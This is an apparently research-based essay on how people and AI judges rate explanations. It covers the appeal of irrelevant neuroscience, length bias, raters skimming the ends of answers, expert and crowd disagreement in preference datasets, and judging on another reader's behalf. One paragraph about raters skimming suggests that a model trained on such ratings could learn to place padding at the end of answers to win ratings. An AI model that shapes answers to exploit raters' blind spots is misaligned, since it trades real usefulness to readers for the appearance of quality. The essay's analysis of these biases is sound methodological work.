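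One of the findings was the curse of knowledge. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The added neuroscience attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuitry, based on brain scans.

The experiment had three groups, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). The added neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and among 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course. It did not raise them among 48 neuroscience experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it. The novices apparently inferred from a reference to the brain that the explanation had identified a cause. When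 such ratings decide which explanation readers get, experts have to read past the addition, and beginners may wrongly believe they have understood something.

But the explanations with neuroscience were always longer, so the novices might simply have liked length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two effects. They wrote short and long explanations with and without neuroscience, and padded the long ones without it with superfluous words about psychology. More than 300 undergraduates and online workers rated the explanations. Neuroscience and length each raised the ratings, independently and by about the same amount.

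Their second experiment is closer to how preference data is collected. In it, 255 people chose between a good and a bad explanation of the same finding. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience, so seeing both versions was not enough to protect them. In a third experiment, with 159 people, plain references to the brain swayed people as much as technical terms did, so warning raters about jargon would address only part of the problem.

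Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, extended the test to six fields, from physics to social science. They added irrelevant detail from a more basic science to each explanation. One question was why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are near. The bad explanation was that head-bobbing is common in the mating season, and the added detail was a sentence linking aggression to testosterone. The versions of each explanation differed in length by at most four words. The raters were 147 online workers and 112 undergraduates taking psychology classes.

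| Difference between explanations | Average rating without | Average rating with |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant neuroscience (Weisberg and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Greater length (same experiment) | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| A real reason instead of a restatement (same experiment) | −0.13 | 0.58 |
| Irrelevant detail from a more basic science (Hopkins and colleagues) | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| A real reason instead of a restatement (same experiment) | 0.53 | 1.76 |

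Each addition raised ratings by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and a real reason raised them three to six times as much, so these raters were not easily fooled. But when a developer compares two answers that both give a real reason, raters may still prefer the one with an addition.

Irrelevant detail swayed the online workers more than the students. It raised the workers' ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but their ratings of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. Among the students, the effect did not differ significantly between bad and good explanations. Education does not easily explain why the workers were more susceptible, because half of those in the 2015 experiment reported an advanced degree. Weisberg and colleagues suggest that students are more sceptical because they are currently part of an educational community. In social science, however, the irrelevant detail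 lowered the ratings.

Väth and colleagues measured expertise on a finer scale. Their 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among less expert participants (*p* < 0.001 for the interaction), and the model's coefficients imply that the benefit disappears a little above the level of a science degree.

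Yet the more expert participants were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Overall, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experts gave restatements two or three points. Väth and colleagues suspect that experts overestimate their own understanding. Another possibility is that an expert who reads a restatement recalls the real mechanism and credits the text with it. Experts did better in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), for which Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate-level training in science or philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that these experts gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66.

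In a classroom version, Väth and colleagues had 887 biology and biochemistry students rate explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's. The result comes from a single item, and the students rated it during a lecture on good scientific practice, so they may have been unusually alert.

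Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, pooled 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised judgements by a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = 0.25, confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). They also found signs of publication bias. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.22 to 0.72, so irrelevant neuroscience could lower judgements in some settings. The effect was stronger when the same people compared material with and without neuroscience, and when people judged their own satisfaction or understanding, both of which preference raters usually do.

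Hopkins and colleagues' broader finding, that irrelevant detail from any more basic science makes explanations more satisfying, is now in doubt. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce the effect in three preregistered online experiments, some of which used identical materials. They suggest that it was weaker than people thought and may be changing over time. *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, reports that a student project also failed to reproduce it (*p* = 0.376). This is weaker evidence, because the project also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations (*p* = 0.062), which suggests that it was too insensitive to detect a smaller effect.

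Other additions may work similarly. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier findings that people prefer explanations with more causes and explanations that add an empty label for the phenomenon. "Interest-rate risk" is such a label for the saver.

### The end of the answer

So far this section has assumed that raters read everything they judge. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports what raters looked at. The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform, and showed them pairs of replies from the "helpful" part of an existing preference dataset. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred until the rater moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record which words each rater uncovered and for how long.

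Raters rarely skipped words at the beginning of a reply but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in replies they rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words in a rejected reply and 15.6 in a chosen one. The researchers conjecture that raters often recognise the weaker reply early and stop reading it.

Raters skip more towards the end of an answer, so if they already like the answer, a needless summary or a few surplus facts there probably won't lower its rating. The extra text may even raise the rating, because raters can see how long an answer is without reading it. An unneeded definition at the start is more likely to hurt, because raters read it and it pushes the useful part further down, where they skip more. A model trained on these ratings could therefore learn to put padding last without learning to leave it out.

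The reading study doesn't test this directly, because it recorded which words people uncovered but not what they knew about the subject. We therefore can't tell whether they skipped padding or something they needed. Blurred text is also unnatural to read. Pairs of raters who agreed had uncovered about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed (58 and 57 per cent), so skimming didn't visibly make the judgements less consistent. But raters who all stop before the last paragraph can agree and still miss what is in it.

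### A liking for length or a need for background

In the same dataset, the chosen replies averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130. This looks like a preference for length, and reward models are known to score longer answers higher. It could equally mean that the longer replies contained something the raters needed.

Raters' choices alone can't show whether they prefer a longer answer for its length or because they need what it adds, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that 65 per cent of raters prefer the two-paragraph answer about bonds to the same answer without its first paragraph. All raters may slightly prefer longer answers, so that 65 per cent of both savers and traders choose the longer one. Or half the raters may be savers, 90 per cent of whom choose it because they need the definition, and the other half traders, 40 per cent of whom choose it. The average is 65 per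 cent in both cases. A developer who corrects for length would remove a bias in the first case, but in the second would remove a paragraph that many readers need.

A few questions about what each rater knows would distinguish the two cases. The developer also has to know who will read the answer before deciding whether the paragraph is padding. If the readers are traders, the savers' strong preference is real but irrelevant to that decision.

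Even then, a need for background could be confused with the appeal of irrelevant science, because both are strongest among people who know little. The saver might choose an answer because it defines a bond or because it mentions interest-rate risk. Testing his understanding would help to separate the two. The definition should help him work out what happens to bond prices when rates fall, but the mention of interest-rate risk should not. Similarly, Bennett and McLaughlin note that neuroscience can give laypeople a sense of understanding without any objective change in what they understand.

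## How ratings of explanations differ between experts and crowd workers

To tell whether raters prefer a longer explanation because they like length or because they need the background, we need some information about what each rater knows, and preference datasets rarely include it. MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons, is an exception. Two crowd workers and two experts, whom the builders had screened for knowledge of a domain, judged every comparison. The two groups choose differently, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from what they know. MultiPref also covers requests of every kind, including recipes and advice about presents, so only some of its answers are explanations.

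### How often the two groups disagree

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the verdicts of experts and crowd workers. The two experts on each comparison disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time, which left no majority verdict, so Jha kept only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6 per cent) on which the members of each group agreed with one another. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these, for example when the experts chose an answer and the crowd workers called a tie. They chose opposite answers on 9.2 per cent, or about 265 comparisons.

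Using all 10,461 comparisons requires a rule for split pairs, and the share of reversals depends heavily on that rule. If split pairs count as ties, only 2.5 per cent of comparisons are reversals. The number of reversals stays at about 265, because a tie cannot be the opposite of another pair's choice, but the total is larger. If split pairs count as choosing answer A, the share rises to 29.8 per cent. Two experts who chose one answer each are then recorded as opposing two crowd workers who both chose B.

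Jha calls 9.2 per cent a minimum because unanimous raters probably had easier comparisons. This follows only if the groups diverge more on harder comparisons, but Jha found that they diverged about equally often whether the models that wrote the answers were close in quality or far apart.

Some reversals between a unanimous pair of experts and a unanimous pair of crowd workers would appear even if the two groups had identical tastes, because two raters agree by luck fairly often. These reversals would still look like serious disagreements by the measure in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which treats agreement between raters as a rough sign of a strong preference. Suppose that every rater, expert or not, has an 80 per cent chance of choosing answer A. Both experts then choose A 64 per cent of the time and B 4 per cent of the time, and so do both crowd workers. The chance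 that the two pairs are unanimous and agree is 0.64² + 0.04², or about 0.41, and the chance that they are unanimous and opposed is 2 × 0.64 × 0.04, or about 0.05. So 11 per cent of the comparisons left after Jha's selection would be reversals.

Real comparisons aren't all like this. When nearly everyone prefers the same answer, chance produces hardly any reversals. Chance therefore accounts for an unknown part of the 9.2 per cent. It would help to know whether experts disagree with crowd workers more often than with each other, but Jha doesn't report this.

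Results from a second dataset, MT-Bench, also suggest caution. Some of its answers were judged by both the benchmark's authors and experts they had recruited. On the 246 comparisons where neither group was split, the two groups' verdicts differed on 30.5 per cent and were opposite on 8.5 per cent. The rate of opposite verdicts was about the same as in MultiPref, even though neither group was made up of crowd workers.

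### Why the ranking of models stays the same

Jha also ranked the six models in MultiPref by how often their answers won, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowd's. The two rankings were identical because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For example, if experts prefer one model's answers on 60 of 100 questions and the crowd disagrees on ten questions, five in each direction, the model still wins 60.

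In MultiPref, the reversals nearly cancelled out. Switching from expert to crowd ratings raised one model's win rate by 2.8 percentage points, lowered another's by 2.1 and moved the rest by amounts in between. The models averaged about 3,500 comparisons each, so chance alone would seldom produce the largest of these shifts. The two groups' preferences probably differ, but only slightly.

Two neighbouring models swap ranks only if the shifts in their scores differ by more than the gap between them. The gaps in this ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38 per cent chance of swapping. When Jha recomputed the rankings from random resamples of the data, at least one model moved in 28 per cent of them. With ten models spread over the same range, the estimated chance that at least one would move is 86 per cent, and with twenty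 it is almost certain. Much of the match between the rankings is therefore due to there being only six models.

A reward model learns from individual comparisons, and Jha expects it to pick up the disagreements that a ranking averages away, but did not test this. The model may pick up only some of them, because training also averages, in effect, over similar questions and answers. Scattered reversals could therefore cancel out, though a consistent preference for fewer steps would not.

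### Which group AI judges resemble

When the raters are AI models, it matters whose choices their ratings resemble. Jha had three open-weight models each judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing them every pair of answers in both orders.

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Lean towards crowd | Lean in the analysis planned beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 2.6 points |
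| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |

The larger leans towards the crowd come from comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. The analysis that Jha had committed to beforehand used all the comparisons and combined the two orders. Its leans are smaller, and two of the three confidence intervals touch zero, but every judge leans towards the crowd in both analyses. When the majorities of the two groups differed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B agreed with the crowd 46.3 per cent of the time, with the experts 34.0 per cent and with neither in the remaining cases.

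A slight lean towards the crowd is therefore plausible, but the order of the answers matters much more. Swapping the answers reversed the judges' verdicts in 24 to 45 per cent of comparisons. Jha first attributed the lean to random noise in the labels, but withdrew that explanation because it implied that the most consistent judge would lean most, and that judge leaned least. The models may instead have learned crowd workers' preferences in training, but Jha had no records of that training and could not check. Whatever the cause, an AI judge's reported rate of agreement with people depends partly on which people the developer hired.

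### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Raters clearly diverged on about 39 per cent of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these divergent comparisons and assigned causes by hand, sometimes several to one comparison.

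| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Expertise that the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |

Refusals and matters of taste in creative writing account for most of the remainder. The last cause in the table, which Zhang and colleagues call complexity, is the closest to audience mismatch. In one example, someone has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants to know what it means. One answer describes a thought experiment about a problem with the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which is little help to someone who has never heard of that interpretation. The other says the thought experiment illustrates the seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics.

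Mismatch could cause more than a tenth of disagreements, since a beginner who wants definitions and a specialist who doesn't will also appear to disagree about the amount of detail. The share could also be lower, because two people with the same knowledge may like different levels of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, and the MultiPref figures combine experts and crowd workers.

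Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) reported in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* that annotators found it difficult to judge long answers and the correctness of technical content. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, economics and law. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked in it, for instance as a teacher. The specialists chose between two answers to questions from a history forum on Reddit and from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They also wrote a paragraph to justify each choice, and each question took them 15 to 30 minutes.

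Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these justifications with 50 from crowd workers who had rated answers by WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 justifications and the crowd workers in 20. One specialist rejected an answer because it wrongly said that blood thinners break down clots. Completeness was the deciding reason for 12 specialists and 6 crowd workers. Crowd workers were much more likely to decide based on conciseness or specific details. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding reason in both groups, and equally common in each.

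The two groups judged different questions and answers, so some of the contrast may come from the material. The specialists' justifications were also about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy or anything else. A difference of 12 to 6 in samples of 50 could easily be due to chance.

Experts and crowd workers both care about ease of understanding, but they may not want the same text, because the curse of knowledge may make an answer with gaps seem easy to an expert.

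Another part of the study is more useful here because it compares specialists with a lay audience on the same answers. In 65 pairs, Reddit users had written both answers, and one had received more upvotes from readers. On average, the specialists preferred the more popular answer 62.4 per cent of the time, ranging from 40 per cent in computing to 80 per cent in history. Across the study, two specialists in the same field agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time. Audience mismatch would produce this lower agreement with forum readers, but readers also upvote jokes and early replies, and no field had more than ten such pairs.

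### Whether experts prefer longer answers

In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), experts and crowd workers judged the same answers. The experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They were not specialists, and the 40 questions, such as how to deal with stress, required no special knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote answers of about 100 or about 50 words, some correct and others with deliberate factual or language mistakes. The 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 comparisons, and the experts judged a sample of 200.

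Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A larger lead in Elo means more frequent wins. The table shows how far long answers led short ones of the same kind.

| Judgement | Lead among crowd workers | Lead among experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall choice, correct answers | 121 | 133 |
| Overall choice, average over all six kinds of answer | 93 | 154 |
| Helpfulness only, correct answers | 62 | 229 |

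When raters judged helpfulness separately, the experts favoured longer answers much more strongly than the crowd did. Longer answers led by 229 Elo points among experts and 62 among the crowd, which correspond to winning about 79 and 59 per cent of comparisons. Wu and Aji had defined helpfulness partly by the depth of an answer, so experts who followed the definition had a reason to choose the longer one.

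It is uncertain whether the experts preferred long answers more than the crowd did when they weighed everything together. Wu and Aji report that the experts showed the least bias towards length of all the judges, based on which answers they picked, yet the experts' ratings put long answers further ahead on average than the crowd's did. The experts' ratings were more spread out in general, which tends to widen every gap, and with 200 comparisons across twelve versions, chance could have had a large effect.

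Errors in the answers explain some of the differences between the groups. Crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones (1,025 against 970), while experts strongly preferred the short correct ones (1,029 against 892). One of the faulty answers recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Disagreements like this are unrelated to how much explanation a reader needs.

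### Covering a topic and connecting its steps

In both studies, experts asked for more in at least some respects. The specialists in Xu and colleagues' study preferred the longer answer in 68 per cent of comparisons, while the crowd workers who rated WebGPT's answers chose the longer one 52 to 57 per cent of the time. This counts against the simplest version of the audience-mismatch argument, in which a physicist picks a one-line explanation of why the sky is blue because she needs no more.

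However, an answer can be longer because it covers more of the topic or because it spells out more of the links between its points. In Xu and colleagues' study, a specialist who compared two answers about why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides wanted more causes. The specialist preferred the answer that mentioned hormones and the environment to the one that offered a single theory, and remarked that both had left out genetics.

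A beginner may instead be confused by a missing step in the explanation. For example, an answer might say that follicles on top of the head are more sensitive to a hormone called DHT, but not that DHT shrinks follicles. Without that fact, the reader can't see why the sensitivity causes baldness. Adding a paragraph on genetics would satisfy the specialist but leave this gap. A rater who prefers answers with more causes could therefore overlook missing steps and choose a longer answer that is no easier for a beginner to understand.

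The justifications can't show whether this happened. Xu and colleagues counted an answer as complete if it addressed all aspects of the question or gave all the information needed to clarify it, so either a missing cause or a missing link would make an answer incomplete. A direct test would need four answers about baldness, each giving one cause or three, with the links either spelled out or omitted. Specialists and beginners would choose between them, and the researchers would test what the beginners had understood.

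In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the two, although they studied members of the public with different degrees of familiarity with a topic, not experts and crowd workers. They chose ten research papers that had been popular on Reddit and summarized each at three levels of complexity. The most complex summaries used sentences from the paper itself and averaged 483 words. In each of three studies, about 200 people recruited online read one summary at each level, all from different papers, and rated how easy each was to read, among other things. They also rated their familiarity with the topic, from 1 (never heard of it) to 5 (had written research papers on it).

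A science writer wrote the simplest summaries in study 1. In study 2, an AI model wrote them and could omit information. In study 3, the researchers instructed a newer model to explain details rather than remove them. The table shows how much easier readers found the simplest summaries than the most complex ones, in points on a five-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

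| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of simplest summaries | 359 words | 259 words | 1,005 words |
| Share of the information kept | 48% | 42% | 98% |
| Advantage at familiarity 1 | 1.5* | 1.6* | 0.4* |
| Advantage at familiarity 2 | 0.8* | 0.7* | 0.7* |
| Advantage at familiarity 3 | 0.7* | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Advantage at familiarity 4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at familiarity 5 | no readers | 0.1 | −0.3 |

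In the first two studies, the less people knew about the topic, the more they gained from the simplest summaries. More familiar readers did not dislike these summaries, and in study 2 they found all the versions about equally easy. If such readers worked as raters, their choice could easily depend on something other than ease, such as tone or length.

The results for familiar readers are less certain than those for beginners. Only 26 ratings in study 1 came from people at level 4, so the advantage of 0.6 may well be real despite not being statistically significant. Study 2 had many more, but 54 of its 573 ratings came from people who said they had written research papers on the topic, which is hard to believe of an online crowd reading about a random selection from ten papers. August and colleagues also removed more people from that study for admitting to cheating.

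Familiar readers behaved differently even where their ratings did not differ, so a developer who collected only ratings would have missed the difference. Each summary had five sections that readers had to click to open. In study 2, the most familiar readers skipped almost one more section in the simplest version than in the most complex one. Across the studies, readers most often skipped the section on the research's limitations.

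Studies 2 and 3 suggest that covering more of a topic does not necessarily make a summary easier to follow. The simplest summaries in study 2 left out more than half of the information. Those in study 3 kept nearly all of it and explained the difficult parts, which made them twice as long as the complex version. Among readers new to the topic, the simplest summaries' advantage fell from 1.6 points in study 2 to 0.4 in study 3. These readers apparently liked having less to take in, and explaining everything did not make up for the extra reading. A specialist who asks for completeness would give them more to take in.

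The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different people and different AI models. August and colleagues also asked readers how easy the text was and how confident they felt, but did not test their understanding. Beginners might learn more from a thousand-word text even if they enjoy it less. August and colleagues suggest that longer plain summaries can still be worthwhile when complete information is vital, as between a clinician and a patient, but only for people who know little about the subject.

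Experts who edit a text may also make it harder in order to keep it precise. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026), readers from other scientific and technical fields compared summaries of computer science papers with versions that an AI model had simplified, and found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements. Computer scientists then produced their own versions, guided by the readers' marks on difficult words. By a standard readability formula, the 47 edited summaries were harder to read than the AI's versions, at US school grade 13.0 compared with 12.1. In one summary, they changed "computer-based dictionary" back to the original "computational lexicon".

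These experts were editing, not rating, and were told to keep technical terms where accuracy required them. A readability formula only measures things like word and sentence length, so it can't show whether the edits made the summaries less useful to readers. But the example shows how someone can improve a text by a specialist's standards while putting back a term that an outsider would have to look up.

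### Degrees of expertise

So far, "expert" has meant someone with a degree in the subject, someone with a degree in anything, or someone who passed a screening. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) varied how well the same people knew what they were judging. Its five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, ranked long research reports by AI systems. Four of them served as near experts, judging reports on existing computer science questions that they had picked as close to their own field. All five also served as deep experts. They wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them.

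Hwang and colleagues found that an AI judge's overall scores matched the preferences of near experts in 65.0 per cent of 60 pairs and those of deep experts in 57.3 per cent of 75 pairs. They conclude that the judge resembles a near expert more than a deep one. With so few pairs, a gap of this size would appear more than a third of the time even if depth of expertise made no difference. Even that calculation favours their conclusion, because it treats the pairs as independent when each question supplied three of them and the same few people made all the judgements.

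The pattern also depends on what the experts were judging. When they marked which passages of a report were irrelevant, the AI judge agreed more with deep experts (54.7 per cent) than with near experts (43.3 per cent). It agreed more with near experts (63.3 against 53.3 per cent) on whether a report's citations supported its claims. When the researchers showed experts the judge's reasons for disagreeing about relevance, near experts accepted its view more often, while deep experts tended more to call the difference a matter of opinion. Someone less sure of a topic may therefore end up closer to the AI judge simply by deferring to it.

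Unlike the near experts, the deep experts had asked the questions themselves. Each was both the rater and the intended reader, and knew exactly what he or she had wanted to find out. Some of the lower agreement may come from that rather than from deeper knowledge. The questions also differed, and one of the AI systems had been replaced.

Experts also disagreed with one another. When two of them ranked the same reports on questions assigned at random, they gave the same verdict on 55.0 per cent of pairs, counting it as a disagreement when one chose a report and the other called a tie. Giving those cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9 per cent. Their ratings of separate qualities show that they valued different things. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. A developer who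 replaces one specialist with an equally knowledgeable one may therefore get a different preferred answer.

Hwang and colleagues advise developers to match raters to the purpose of the evaluation. Raters who judge a report's detailed content need to know the topic's nuances, and one way to find such raters is to have experts write their own questions. Near experts may be better for checking how well an AI judge predicts what general users will think, because specialists' knowledge can lead them to judgements that those users would not share. The advice is reasonable even if the gap between 65.0 and 57.3 per cent is due to chance. But the near experts in this study were researchers judging reports on computer science, and someone asking why people go bald on top of the head is much further from being a specialist than they were.

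## What happens when raters judge on behalf of another reader

If a developer can't find raters who know as little as the intended readers, they could ask better-informed raters to judge on the readers' behalf. For the question "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", a short answer might be that penicillin inhibits the enzymes that cross-link peptidoglycan, so the cell bursts. A longer one might be that a bacterium has a tough wall, which human cells lack, and that penicillin stops the bacterium from building this wall properly, so the weakened cell takes in water until it bursts.

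The developer could ask a pharmacist which answer she prefers, and she might choose the short one. If he asks which would suit a patient who gave up biology at sixteen, she might choose the longer one. Instead of asking her, he could give the answers to such patients and then ask them why penicillin doesn't burst human cells too.

A pharmacist who rates an explanation on a patient's behalf can be wrong about the patient, though she can hardly be wrong about her own preference. If nobody checks with the patient, her mistake looks just like a correct judgement in the data. Testing patients directly avoids this mistake, but each answer then needs patients to read it and a well-chosen question to test them with.

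### What the instructions ask for

OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT mixed the pharmacist's two tasks. They described a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the user's task, which requires a judgement about somebody else. But for borderline cases, they told raters to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. A pharmacist who follows this advice starts with the patient's needs but falls back on her own when the choice is close, as it may often be when two correct explanations differ only in depth.

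The instructions left raters to guess what the user knew. Companies have published little about their current instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether raters now get a description of the reader.

### Raters in the role of a teacher

Joshi and colleagues asked people to judge explanations for others in one study and for themselves in another. Both studies used explanations by a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the first study, GPT-4 answered each of 400 "why" questions three times, once each for adults whose education had ended with elementary school, high school or a graduate degree. The raters were crowd workers with at least a high school education, not teachers. They took the role of an educator and said which of these groups each explanation suited, without knowing which it was meant for. Three raters judged each explanation, and the majority verdict counted.

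The raters picked the intended group for about 50 per cent of GPT-4's explanations, where guessing would give 33 per cent. They picked it for 79 per cent of the explanations that the researchers had gathered from the web for 40 of the questions. The difference probably has more to do with the explanations than with the raters. GPT-4's three versions were often alike, and raters thought most of them suited high school. The web explanations came from sources as different as a Reddit forum for simple explanations, blogs and pages for lay readers, and academic papers. Raters could recognise the style of an academic paper without considering whether anyone would understand it.

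The raters' comments suggest that they relied heavily on style. Most mentioned vocabulary, sentence structure or the amount of detail. One rater thought an explanation of blood types was too advanced for elementary school because it used the words "molecules" and "antigens". Of seven automatic measures of the text, estimated reading time was the most closely associated with the raters' choices, and it depends only on the number of characters. But length is a poor guide to whether an explanation skips steps, as the misled computer experts in Wittwer and colleagues' study showed.

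A deeper comment concerned an explanation that GPT-4 had written for high-school readers, which said that the brain has folds to increase its surface area and compared this to fitting more circuits into a computer chip. The rater judged it suitable for graduates because it assumed that readers would see why more surface means more processing, and because the comparison required some knowledge of electronics. The rater had noticed a step that the reader would have to supply, which is what a developer would want from someone judging on a reader's behalf.

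In the second study, adults with no formal qualifications, adults with a high school education, and graduates in physics or psychology judged explanations for themselves. Each participant saw an explanation at a random level and said whether it introduced a concept that was new to them. If they said no, they moved up a level. If they said yes, they then said whether the concept connected to something they already knew, and moved down a level if it didn't. An explanation counted as informative if the participant said yes both times. The study covered 40 questions, with five participants from each group per question.

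Physics graduates found an informative explanation at their own level for only 19 per cent of the questions. Across all groups, web explanations were about a fifth more informative than GPT-4's.

The gap between the two studies' results may overstate how badly raters judge for others, because the two groups answered different questions. The first study's raters chose the level of education that each explanation suited, and they had matched every GPT-4 explanation in the second study to its intended group. The physicists in the second study seldom found anything informative in the explanations meant for graduates, but nobody had asked the raters whether a physicist would learn a new concept. An explanation of day and night can suit a physicist without telling her anything new. The researchers had also removed questions that laypeople did not expect to be able to answer, even with outside help,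 so the remaining ones gave graduates little to learn. This can't fully explain why the physicists found so little informative, since the web explanations did better on the same questions.

The procedure lowers the 19 per cent figure because it ended as soon as a participant found an explanation informative. A physicist who learned something from the high-school version never saw the graduate one. A degree is also only a rough guide to knowledge, since a physicist may know no more than anyone else about why fruit turns sweet. To measure how accurately raters judge for others, researchers would have to ask them to predict how particular readers would respond, then compare the predictions with those readers' own responses.

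### Telling raters who is asking

The pharmacist might judge better with a description of the patient. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when raters receive details about the person asking. It started with 3,580 questions and requests from five collections used to compare language models. Three AI models all classified 1,881 of these as needing more context. The models then generated about nine follow-up questions per request, each with possible answers. For someone making a first pumpkin pie, the questions covered dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. In a check on a sample, most people considered about 76 per cent of the follow-up questions important.

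In the human experiment, raters compared answers from three pairs of models in three conditions. The details went to nobody, to the raters only, or to both the raters and the models that wrote the answers. Three people judged each of 100 examples per pair and condition, which gave 2,700 ratings.

Agreement averaged 66 to 71 per cent, depending on the pair of models, when neither the raters nor the models had the details. It rose to 71 to 75 per cent when only the raters had them, and to 74 to 76 per cent when the models had them too. The increases ranged from 2.7 to 8.7 points, and only the largest was statistically significant.

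These percentages make agreement look stronger than it was. They give the share of the three raters who chose the majority verdict, so a two-to-one split counts as 67 per cent. Three people who chose at random and called a tie one time in ten would average about 69 per cent. The raters therefore agreed barely more often than chance when they lacked the details, and a little more often when they had them.

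Raters who received the details also did a different task, which may explain some of the increase in agreement. They first checked whether each answer met each requirement, then gave an overall preference. A checklist can make raters more consistent without helping them understand the reader better. When one answer met more requirements than the other, agreement reached 77 to 83 per cent.

The details also changed which models won, though not always in the condition one would expect. The table shows the first model's lead over the second in each pair, in percentage points, with a minus sign where it trailed.

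| Judges and pair of models | No details | Details for judges only | Details for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| People: Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| People: Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| AI: GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| AI: Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | 0 | −10 | +51 |
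| AI: Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | +16 | −6 | +28 |

When only the human raters had details about the asker, the same model stayed ahead in every pair. Two of the three human rankings flipped once the models had also used the details to write their answers, but the raters were then judging different texts. The details affected the AI judges more: giving them to the judges alone reversed two rankings and turned a near tie into a ten-point lead for Llama. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges check more systematically whether an answer meets the stated requirements.

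The human results are imprecise, because each lead comes from fewer than 100 comparisons and could easily be off by 20 points. Many verdicts could also have changed but cancelled out, leaving the ranking stable, as the reversals between experts and crowd workers did in MultiPref. The experiment therefore shows only that describing the asker had no clear effect on which model came out ahead, not that it left human choices unchanged.

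The main difficulty in applying these results to explanations is that the details covered much more than expertise, including budget, age, location, and preferred length and format. If a rater learns that someone who asks "Is coffee good for you?" has high blood pressure, she can check whether an answer addresses it. But if she learns that someone who asks about antibiotics is a beginner in biology, she still has to work out what a beginner can follow. The results don't separate these two kinds of detail, so most of the gain in agreement could have come from requirements that are easy to check.

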